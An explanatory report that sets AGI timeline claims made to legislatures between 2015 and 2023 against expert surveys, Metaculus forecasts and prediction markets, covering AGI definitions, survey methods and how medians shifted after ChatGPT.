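# AGI timeline claims made to legislatures, 2015 to 2023, compared with surveys, forecasts and events

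## What an AGI timeline claim is and how it can be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. An AGI timeline claim is a statement about when AGI will, may or will not arrive. Between 2015 and 2023, the US Congress, the UK Parliament and the European Parliament heard many such claims from company founders, professors, officials and their own members. Some speakers named a year or a range of years. Others said only that AGI was decades away, or that it might come sooner than most people thought.

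A prediction about AI is easy to check if it includes a date and an event that anyone could recognise. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade. It took 40 years, and *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the White House's National Science and Technology Council, cites his prediction as an example of excessive optimism about AI. Claims about AGI are harder to check because they often lack a date and people disagree about what the event would look like.

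### Narrow AI and AGI

Narrow AI is AI built for one task or a small set of tasks, such as translating text, recognising faces or playing Go. In the record of a June 2018 U.S. House hearing, Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrated its limits by comparing a human driver with driving software. A person who can drive a car can also drive a small truck after a few awkward moments, but software trained to drive the car might crash the truck, because the camera sits higher and the vehicle brakes and turns differently. Engineers at that time had to retrain the software from scratch.

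Difficulty matters as well as breadth, since a system might manage many easy tasks and no hard ones. Brockman made this point on behalf of OpenAI, the AI developer he co-founded, in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, a written statement for the same hearing. He placed AGI far along a spectrum that already ran from old single-purpose programs to the more adaptable systems of 2018, and called the post-AGI world "more of an arbitrary marker" than a destination. Anyone who gives a year for AGI has to decide where to put that marker, and two short definitions show how much the year depends on that decision.

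OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it in cognitive terms, as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Researchers measure this with the kinds of tests psychologists give people and combine the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

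Suppose that in 2030 a company sells a system that does most paid work better than people do but cannot store what it learns from one week to the next. It would be AGI under the economic definition but not under the cognitive one, which tests long-term memory. Such a gap is realistic, since *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that AI systems evaluated in 2024 and 2025 were strong in knowledge but fell short of the cognitive standard because they were weak in long-term memory storage. Conversely, a system could pass every test that an educated adult passes and still do nothing until someone asks it a question. It would fail OpenAI's definition, which requires autonomy. The cognitive definition does not require autonomy, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticises it for leaving open whether performance on request is enough. A witness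 who had promised AGI by 2030 would be right under one definition and wrong under the other, even if everyone agreed about what the systems could do.

Other wordings change the date again. The National Science and Technology Council wanted performance across "the full range of cognitive tasks", which is a stricter test than doing most paid work. Survey researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but its definition varies between surveys. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave much later dates for the automation of all occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the difference is hard to explain except by the wording or by hasty answers.

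Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee in July 2023 that AGI was "an ill-defined concept". Altman (2025) used nearly the same words in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, although his company's mission is to make AGI benefit everyone. A fair check has to use the speaker's own definition, or, if the speaker gave none, the broad one given at the start of this section, which makes the verdict less precise.

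### How legislators come to hear a claim

A date in a prepared document deserves different weight from one given on the spot under questioning. The five forms of claim that matter are written statements, oral answers, answers to later written questions, advisory reports and legislators' own remarks.

In the US Senate, a witness normally files a written statement 24 to 72 hours before the hearing and then summarises it aloud. Committees seldom limit the statement's length, according to the Congressional Research Service guide *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). The witness therefore has time to take advice and room for definitions, reasons and caveats. Brockman's 2018 statement includes all three. He argued at some length that AGI could come sooner than most people expected, gave no date, and added that it seemed "unwise to be too confident in either direction".

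Even in prepared statements, witnesses respond to questions chosen by someone else. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2018) gave the hearing's purpose as understanding the difference between narrow and general intelligence, so the witnesses had to discuss AGI whether or not they thought it a useful subject. House of Commons select committees similarly publish calls for evidence with set questions, and anyone may reply. According to the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), committees often choose their oral witnesses from among those who wrote in.

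Oral answers are hastier than written statements. Some Senate committees allow each senator five minutes per witness in the first round. Commons committees usually skip opening statements and begin with questions. Their staff can tell witnesses informally what to expect, but members may ask about something else. A date given orally may therefore be little more than a first thought. It may also be franker, because a questioner can press for a number that a careful writer would leave out. In 2016, Brockman told a Senate hearing that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", The Register (2016) reported. His written statement of 2018 has no such range. Finding these oral answers requires reading full transcripts, because the testimony that Senate committees post online often leaves out the questions and answers, according to the U.S. Senate's *Committees FAQ*.

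After a hearing, members can send witnesses further questions in writing. The June 2018 subcommittees kept their record open for two weeks to allow this, and the published U.S. House of Representatives record includes the replies. Barbara Comstock, who chaired one of the subcommittees, asked several witnesses which research path would best advance AGI. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits and advises Congress, replied that his office's assessment had not focused on the distinction between narrow AI and AGI. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li cautioned against making AGI the focus. Comstock had not asked for a date, and neither witness gave one. Witnesses have time to make a written reply exact or evasive. These replies are easy to overlook because they can be printed at the back of the volume, as the written questions to all three witnesses are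 in the U.S. Senate record of its best-known AI hearing, held in May 2023.

Advisory reports take the longest to produce and involve the most people. For its 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council set up a subcommittee in May, which drew on five public workshops and 161 responses to a public request for information. A second committee then reviewed the text before publication in October. This process removes careless statements, but it can also hide disagreement. The main text puts general AI "at least decades" away and calls this the consensus of private-sector experts, while a footnote gives the spread of expert opinion, from 2030 to centuries ahead. Reports can also be out of date by the time they are delivered. At the 2018 hearing, Representative Bill Foster complained that Congress was receiving the Government Accountability Office's report a year after the expert meeting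 behind it, and that opinions about AI become outdated even within a year.

Finally, legislators make claims themselves, usually while asking a question. Nobody checks these remarks beforehand. They are useful as evidence of which ideas were circulating at the hearing.

Rules against lying to a committee do little to help check a timeline claim, because an honest forecast can still be wrong by decades. Senate committees also rarely put witnesses under oath at legislative hearings, though knowingly misleading a Commons committee is a contempt of the House.

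### Which claims count

A claim belongs in the comparison if it dates from 2015 to 2023, was addressed to a legislature or relied on by one in its proceedings, and gives some indication of when AGI might arrive. An executive-branch report therefore counts only if legislators or their witnesses used it. Altman's May 2025 testimony, which put AGI within President Trump's term, is too late to count, except as evidence of how opinion changed.

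A statement meets the timing condition if it rules out some dates or at least leans toward an earlier or later arrival. "Decades away" and "sooner than is commonly believed" both qualify, but a remark that AGI would be valuable or dangerous does not. Carbonell's 2018 statement to the House that he viewed AGI as an aspirational goal does not count, because it describes a research aim without any timing. In 2023 Klon Kitchen, a technology policy analyst, called a forecast of AGI within five years aspirational. He was expressing doubt about a date, so his remark counts.

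Kitchen was responding to a second-hand claim, and such claims need careful reading. In the U.S. House of Representatives record of the July 2023 hearing, Representative Ro Khanna recalled a conversation in which the entrepreneur Elon Musk had said that AGI was "5 to 6 years away", and asked the witnesses for their own view. Kitchen's reply was about AGI "in the next 5 years", and Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist, added that it would "obviously" not come in five. Strictly read, neither witness ruled out AGI arriving in the sixth year, which Musk's reported forecast included.

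Retelling a claim can change its strength as well as the number of years it gives. In The Register's account, Brockman thought in 2016 that AGI "could be" ten to a hundred years away. When Altman recalled this for the Senate in 2025, he said "probably" instead.

For a second-hand claim, this report names both the person who relayed it and the person said to have made it. The claim is good evidence of what the legislature heard. It counts for or against the original speaker only if that speaker's own words are on record, in which case the report uses the original wording and date. If several people repeat the same claim, the report counts it once.

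### Putting probabilities on years

A complete AGI forecast is a probability distribution, which gives the chance that AGI will have arrived by the end of each year. This probability cannot fall from one year to the next, and it need not reach 100%, because the forecaster may think that AGI might never come. The median forecast is the year in which the probability reaches 50%. A median of 2050 means that the forecaster considers AGI as likely to arrive by the end of 2050 as to arrive later or never, not that they expect it in that particular year.

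Witnesses almost never give a probability distribution. "Ten to a hundred years" is a range with no probability attached, so the speaker might have been 60% or 99% sure of it. "Decades" has a rough lower limit and no upper one. The National Science and Technology Council is unusual in partly clarifying the word, because the letter at the front of its report calls human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. But "very unlikely" could still mean a 10% chance or a 1% chance.

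Two different things can go wrong with a forecast, and an invented example separates them. Ana and Ben both testify in 2018.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 2045 | 2050 | 2055 |
| Ben | 2028 | 2050 | 2100 |

Suppose that AGI arrives in 2030. Ana's and Ben's medians were both 20 years too late, but Ben had allowed at least a 10% chance of AGI by then, while Ana had almost ruled it out. Ana was overconfident, because her range was narrower than she had grounds for. If AGI arrives in 2090 instead, both medians were too early, and Ana was still overconfident. The opposite fault, underconfidence, is spreading the probability wider than the evidence warrants. A witness in 2018 who gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by Christmas that year would have been underconfident.

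The usual way to detect either fault is to check calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if things they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts, but AGI will arrive at most once, and most witnesses spoke about it only once or twice. Ana could even say she was unlucky, since events with a 5% chance do happen. So judging whether a witness was overconfident depends mainly on whether the evidence available at the time could support such a narrow range or such a flat denial.

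### Three tests

Comparing a claim with forecasts from the same time shows whether the witness gave legislators a fair picture of informed opinion. The standard is the survey or forecasting platform (a site that pools many people's probability estimates) that was available to the witness and is nearest in date to the claim. A claim that matches the forecasts may still be false, because the forecasts may be wrong too. Disagreeing with them is not a fault in itself. Brockman told the House explicitly that he was departing from the common view, and gave his reasons.

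Comparing a claim with events is the strongest test, but the one least often available. If a witness says that AGI will come by 2029, the claim is proved right if AGI arrives by then, but it can be proved wrong only when 2029 ends. If a witness says that AGI will not come before 2029, the claim is proved wrong if AGI arrives earlier, but it can be proved right only when 2029 begins. Counting from July 2023, Musk's reported five to six years end in July 2029, and Mahmoudian's five years end in July 2028. In December 2026 both claims are unresolved, meaning that the date has not passed and the event has not clearly happened.

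An unresolved claim can be checked against later forecasts instead of events. If people with several more years of evidence have moved towards a witness's date, that counts slightly in the witness's favour. Later forecasts are still opinions, though, and they can move in either direction, so a verdict based on them can change. In 2020, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, was 50 years away. By February 2026 the median was 2033, 80,000 Hours reports, but it had moved two years later over the preceding year.

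An unresolved claim can be only partly judged. Readers can already assess its definition, its fit with the forecasts of the day and the width of its range. They can also assess any of the speaker's reasons that can now be checked. Brockman, for example, expected in 2018 that the computing power available for AI could grow substantially each year for at least five more years, a period that ended in 2023. Judging whether the date itself was too early or too late usually has to wait, sometimes for a very long time. Brockman's range from 2016 opened in late 2026 and ends in 2116. Even after the date passes, people may disagree about whether the definition was met. If the AI of 2029 does most office work but still fails the memory tests, they will disagree about whether Musk's reported forecast was right.

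Another problem is that, until AGI arrives, predictions can be proved wrong only for being too early. Someone who told a parliament that AGI was a century away can't be proved wrong until it appears, even if later evidence has made the claim look unlikely. A simple count of failed predictions in 2026 would therefore make the optimists look worse than the sceptics, even if the sceptics were further from the truth.

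## Surveys of AI researchers, 2012 to 2023

Seven surveys from 2012 to 2023 are the main record of what AI researchers expected when witnesses testified. Their median predictions range from 2040 to 2065, but their questions were not all about the same event, and some results were published years after the researchers answered.

### Who answered, and about what

Witnesses in 2015 and 2016 had one survey of this kind to draw on. Müller and Bostrom published a short version in 2014 and the full paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, in 2016. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they sent a questionnaire to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 (31%) replied. Müller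 and Bostrom avoided the term AGI, which might have linked the questionnaire to one camp, and instead used HLMI, defined as a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Assuming that science would continue without major disruption, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

Participants in the AGI conferences strongly influenced the overall median of 2040. They supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their own median was also 2040. The median was 2048 for the philosophy conference and 2050 for both the Greek researchers and the most cited authors, 29 of whom replied.

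Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, suspected that AGI enthusiasts had skewed Müller and Bostrom's results towards earlier dates. In January and February 2017, he gave the same definition of HLMI to 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts (Walsh 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*). The AI authors' median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI were 2035, 2061 and 2109, and the roboticists' were 2033, 2065 and 2118. The last date on the answer sheet was 2100, so the 90% years are rough. Walsh also asked 548 readers of a news website, whose medians of 2026, 2039 and 2060 were the closest to Müller and Bostrom's. The choice of respondents explains only part of the difference, since even Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors expected HLMI 11 years earlier than Walsh's AI authors did.

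Walsh also describes a March 2016 poll in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when "superintelligence" would arrive. The question described this as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, which is a more demanding standard than HLMI. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

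*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey conducted in May and June 2016. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more strictly than earlier surveys had, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2025 and 2061.

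Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed attendees at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. Attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the rest, much as AGI researchers had in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports another survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, conducted in September and October 2019. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 524 (20%) replied, yielding 289 usable forecasts of HLMI. The definition of HLMI changed again, to machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2034, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2107.

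AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, then reran the 2016 questionnaire almost unchanged. In the summer of 2022 it collected 738 replies from NeurIPS and ICML authors. In October 2023 it widened the survey to six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses (15%). The 50% year was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one.

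| Survey | Asked | First public | 10% year | 50% year (median) | 90% year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom | Nov 2012 to May 2013 | 2014 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 survey | May to June 2016 | May 2017 | 2025 | 2061 | – |
| Walsh, AI authors | Jan to Feb 2017 | June 2017 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh, roboticists | Jan to Feb 2017 | June 2017 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
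| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | Jan 2019 | – | 2043 (for 90% of tasks) | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sept to Oct 2019, part in March 2020 | June 2022 | 2034 | 2060 | 2107 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 survey | June to Aug 2022 | Aug 2022 | 2029 | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | – |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Oct 2023 | Jan 2024 | 2027 | 2047 | – |

A dash marks a year that the paper does not give.

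A witness at the June 2018 House hearing could have cited either of two recent papers for an estimate of 2061. The survey answers that Zhang and colleagues collected in 2019 did not become available until mid-2022. The newest estimate available at the 2023 congressional hearings was 2059, because the 2047 estimate did not come out until after the end of that year.

Surveys of researchers between 2016 and 2019 used three different definitions of human-level AI but got almost the same median date. The median was 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, 2061 for machines that do most professions as well as a typical person, and 2060 for machines that do over 90% of paid tasks better than the median worker. Grace and colleagues took their agreement with Walsh as a sign that the result holds outside machine learning. It may equally mean that respondents were thinking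 of human-level AI in general and paid little attention to the definition they were given. If so, the surveys can't show whether a witness who used an unusually strict or loose definition disagreed with the field.

### From single answers to one forecast

Each respondent gave only three points, for instance a 10% chance in ten years, 50% in 30 and 90% in 80. Müller and Bostrom took the median year for each probability, leaving out respondents who ticked "never" (4.1% at the 50% level and 16.5% at the 90% level). Counting those answers as infinitely late could only have moved the medians later.

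Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero, rise and level off towards 100%. Two numbers, a shape and a scale, fix each curve, and a computer finds the pair that comes closest to the three answers. The team then averaged the curves year by year. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that HLMI exists by year t, F₂(t) the second's, and so on up to the nth, the combined forecast is

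F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the 50% year is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Suppose that three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 80%, 50% and 2%. The middle researcher's median is 2050, but the average of the three is only 44%, so the combined forecast reaches 50% some time later.

The method used to combine respondents' curves matters most at the ends of the combined curve. A few people who expect HLMI very soon raise the average probability for the early years, and a few who expect it in centuries lower the average for the late ones. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median shape and median scale across all respondents, citing evidence that this gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. When they applied this method to the 2016 answers, the 50% year hardly changed, from 2061 to 2058, but the 10% year moved from 2025 to 2032. This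 difference matters for judging witnesses who dismissed AGI in the near term, because the 10% year is the figure to compare with their claims.

Both methods handle "never" badly because a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn readers about the far end of their curve. The 2023 survey team entered 100 million years for anyone who wrote "never" or "infinity".

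### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts (2022) asked for the same forecast in two ways. It asked some respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing, and others how likely HLMI was in 10, 20 and 40 years. A respondent with a settled view would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

The answers differ widely depending on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had to name years put the 50% point in 2040, while people who had to name probabilities put it in 2057. The published median of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight because nobody knows which wording gives the more accurate forecast. In the 2016 and 2019 surveys, people who had to name years also gave earlier dates.

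Müller and Bostrom's survey and Walsh's survey asked only for years, so a fair comparison should include only those respondents to the later surveys who named a year. On that basis, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a median of 2057. The sequence is then 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2057 in 2016, 2061 among Walsh's AI authors and 2040 in 2023. The samples and definitions differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but researchers who named a year in 2023 gave about the same one as Müller and Bostrom's respondents had a decade earlier, and for a more demanding event.

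### All tasks and all occupations

In its surveys, AI Impacts also asked about "full automation of labor", which it defined as when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. As with HLMI, the question was about what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it. Since occupations are made up of tasks, full automation should become possible at about the same time as HLMI, but respondents predicted it would come generations later.

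| Survey | HLMI, 10% year | HLMI, 50% year | Full automation, 10% year | Full automation, 50% year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

AI Impacts found that researchers asked for probabilities in 2016 gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years, but a 0.01% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by then, which is a thousand times lower.

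Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the two questions drew different answers, but they offer several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted, so some who answered about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. Some may not have considered physical work until they read the word "occupation", or may have answered about adoption despite instructions not to. 80,000 Hours adds that respondents may have expected people to keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even when machines are better at every task.

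The order of the questions may matter too. Before answering the question about full automation, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. If so, this may also help explain why Walsh's dates were later than Müller and Bostrom's, since Walsh's respondents classified up to 70 occupations before answering about HLMI.

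The abstract of the 2017 paper gives two figures, 45 years for all tasks and 120 years for all jobs. A witness could therefore have cited the same page to tell a committee either that researchers expected human-level AI around 2060 or that they did not expect machines to take over all human work until the next century.

### Why the median fell between 2022 and 2023

The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The median for full automation moved 48 years earlier over the second period. ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude came out during that time, and two open letters about the dangers of AI attracted wide publicity. 80,000 Hours concludes that the researchers were as surprised as everyone else by the success of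 these systems.

The change in who was surveyed does not seem to explain the fall. The 2022 survey drew on two publication venues, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey on six, but Grace and colleagues found that the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample held very similar opinions to the whole group. The wording of the question does not explain the fall either, since even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested the change among respondents who named years and found a p-value of 0.0001, so a difference this large would rarely arise by chance if opinion had stayed the same.

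Researchers revised their forecasts for particular skills much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027, which is still later than the 2025 of the 2016 survey. The large revision was therefore in the middle of the forecast curve for HLMI. That pattern fits a general change of mood about the field at least as well as it fits a careful recalculation based on what the new systems could do.

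These figures come from two different samples, so they do not show how any one person's view changed. Zhang and colleagues followed 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined median went from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant. The direction of change also depended on the question's wording. Among the 27 who named years, the typical wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, which suggests earlier arrival. Among the 22 who named probabilities, the typical chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, which suggests later arrival. This small group therefore gives no clear sign that researchers were moving towards earlier dates before ChatGPT.

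### Objections to the surveys

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI research, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, calling it biased and "a waste of time". If sceptics tend to ignore such questionnaires, the published medians are too early. To test this, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents by personal email, but only three responded. Two of them expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's median, and one expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no support for Dreyfus's worry, though they acknowledged that the sample was very small, and three replies are hardly evidence either way.

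Other results suggest that there were more sceptics than the medians imply. Müller and Bostrom report that 123 people at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College answered a question about the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than doing most jobs, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 4.1% who ruled out ever reaching a 50% chance of HLMI. But the gap is wide enough that differences in who answered may also explain part of it.

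The later teams tried harder to avoid this bias. The 2016 invitation left out the survey's content and goals. The 2023 invitation named only a broad topic, the future of AI progress, although it linked to the earlier surveys, and the team offered each respondent $50. Grace and colleagues argue that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey sent to some 20,000 people. They also used public information to compare respondents with non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average recipient, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Citation counts made no significant difference to forecasts, so the shortage of highly cited researchers probably had little effect on the results. The shortage of industry researchers is a greater concern because companies were building the systems that had changed people's minds, but the team found that most of the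 characteristics it checked had little influence on the answers.

As further evidence against bias, Grace and colleagues note that only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts and alarmists cannot have dominated the sample. This is also a weakness, because most of these dates came from people who had not thought a great deal about the question.

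One objection is that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting. 80,000 Hours argues that someone can publish AI papers as a specialist in one kind of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field, and adds that events had already overtaken some of the survey's short-range predictions. Grace and colleagues had addressed the general objection in 2017, acknowledging a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They replied that progress in many technologies is regular over long periods even though single breakthroughs are not, that AI experts can use such trends, and that a combined forecast is usually more accurate than a random individual's.

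The defence is reasonable for skills with a measurable trend, but weaker for HLMI. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant link between respondents' forecasts for specific milestones and their forecasts for HLMI. A good record on the milestones would therefore be little reason to trust the same person's date for HLMI. Forecasts also varied with respondents' backgrounds more than they should have if technical evidence were driving the answers. In 2016, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had taken theirs in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. In 2023, respondents from Asia still gave dates 11 years earlier than the others.

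The survey teams accept that the answers are inconsistent. Grace and colleagues write that if small changes in wording produce large changes in the forecast, even the combined answer to any one question is not an accurate guide. They still think researchers' educated guesses should be considered alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and the work of specialist forecasters. Müller and Bostrom claimed less, saying that their aim was to "gauge the perception" of experts. As measures of opinion, the surveys are a fair standard for judging a witness who told legislators what the field believed, but a much poorer one for judging a witness who said when AGI would come. A ten-year difference between that witness's date and the median means little when a change of wording alone can move the median by 17 years.

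## Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and forecasting groups up to 2023

Forecasting platforms keep questions open and show a current estimate every day, whereas surveys may be years apart. Readers can therefore compare a claim made in May 2023 with an estimate from about the same time. For AGI, daily estimates of this kind begin in 2020.

### What existed before 2020

Metaculus, where anyone can open an account and forecast, has two main questions about the arrival of AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) opened on 18 January 2020. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), a stricter version, followed on 23 August. Neither question existed when witnesses testified between 2015 and 2019.

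The wording of the January question suggests there was little to compare it with. The text, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), mentions a "stunning diversity of opinion" about general AI, and the only forecasts it cites are two expert surveys. Metaculus also had a yes-or-no question on whether machines would reach parity with people by 2040. Even if that question is older, it gives a probability for only one deadline, so it is useful for checking few of the claims legislators heard.

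Some forecasting went on in private. In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao reported, in a passage reprinted in *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive and that half of them thought it likely within 15 years. Legislators who questioned the company before her report could not have known this. The surveys are therefore the main standard of comparison for claims made from 2015 to 2019.

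### How many estimates become one

Each Metaculus forecaster enters a probability distribution, and the platform publishes the median of their forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. As a rule of thumb, it takes about √n new forecasts to substantially move the median on a question with n forecasters, or only about 17 on a question with 298.

Smaller groups often combine their forecasts through odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the group multiplies its n members' odds together and takes the nth root:

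O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The combined probability is O/(1 + O). Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 70%. The median is 20%, the average is 33%, and the odds method gives 29%.

A prediction market produces a price instead. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2043. If it sells for 30 cents, people read the price as a probability of about 30%. Anyone who thinks the chance is 50% can buy, which pushes the price up. People who stake more have more influence on the price, and people who are wrong lose money. Prices are harder to interpret for distant dates, because a low price may reflect the long wait for payment as much as doubt about AGI. At 5% interest, a dollar due in 20 years is worth about 38 cents today, so even a trader certain of winning would not pay 60 cents for it now.

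The AGI markets that people discussed alongside the Metaculus questions were on Manifold, where traders bet play money. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* probably opened in the first half of 2023, since the median on Metaculus's weakly general question was 18 October 2025 at the time. It attracted 268 traders, who at one point put the chance at 29%. Its creator planned to resolve it by agreement among industry experts, and one commenter refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased. Another Manifold market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, copies Barnett's stricter question, including its criteria.

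### What the two Metaculus questions count as AGI

Each question sets four tests, and a single system has to pass them all.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI (stricter) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
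| Knowledge and reasoning | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a large question-and-answer test of expert knowledge |
| Technical skill | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, counting only the first answer |
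| Acting in an environment | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or an equivalent, from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware |

Both questions also require a "unified" system rather than a bundle of separate programs. It must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while playing a game. A public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers can settle either question. If people dispute the result of the weakly general question, its author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. The relevant date is when the public learns of the system, which may be later than when it first works.

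A typical college graduate can easily pass all of the weakly general tests. Barnett's tests are harder and include a robotics test, which the weakly general list lacks. His question is closer to most claims about AGI made to legislatures, though it still tests four abilities and not most paid work.

### How the medians moved

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the Metaculus readings closest in date to the congressional hearings of May and July 2023. The article appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted it on 18 July. Other readings appear in blog and forum posts, including *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022), *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) and *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*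 (Hadshar, 2023) gives both medians for October 2022.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI, median | General AI (stricter), median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Shortly before mid-April 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | – |
| 3 July 2022 | March 2029 | – |
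| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – |
| 24 March 2023 | about 2025 | about 2033 |
| Between March and July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |

A dash marks a date without a recorded reading.

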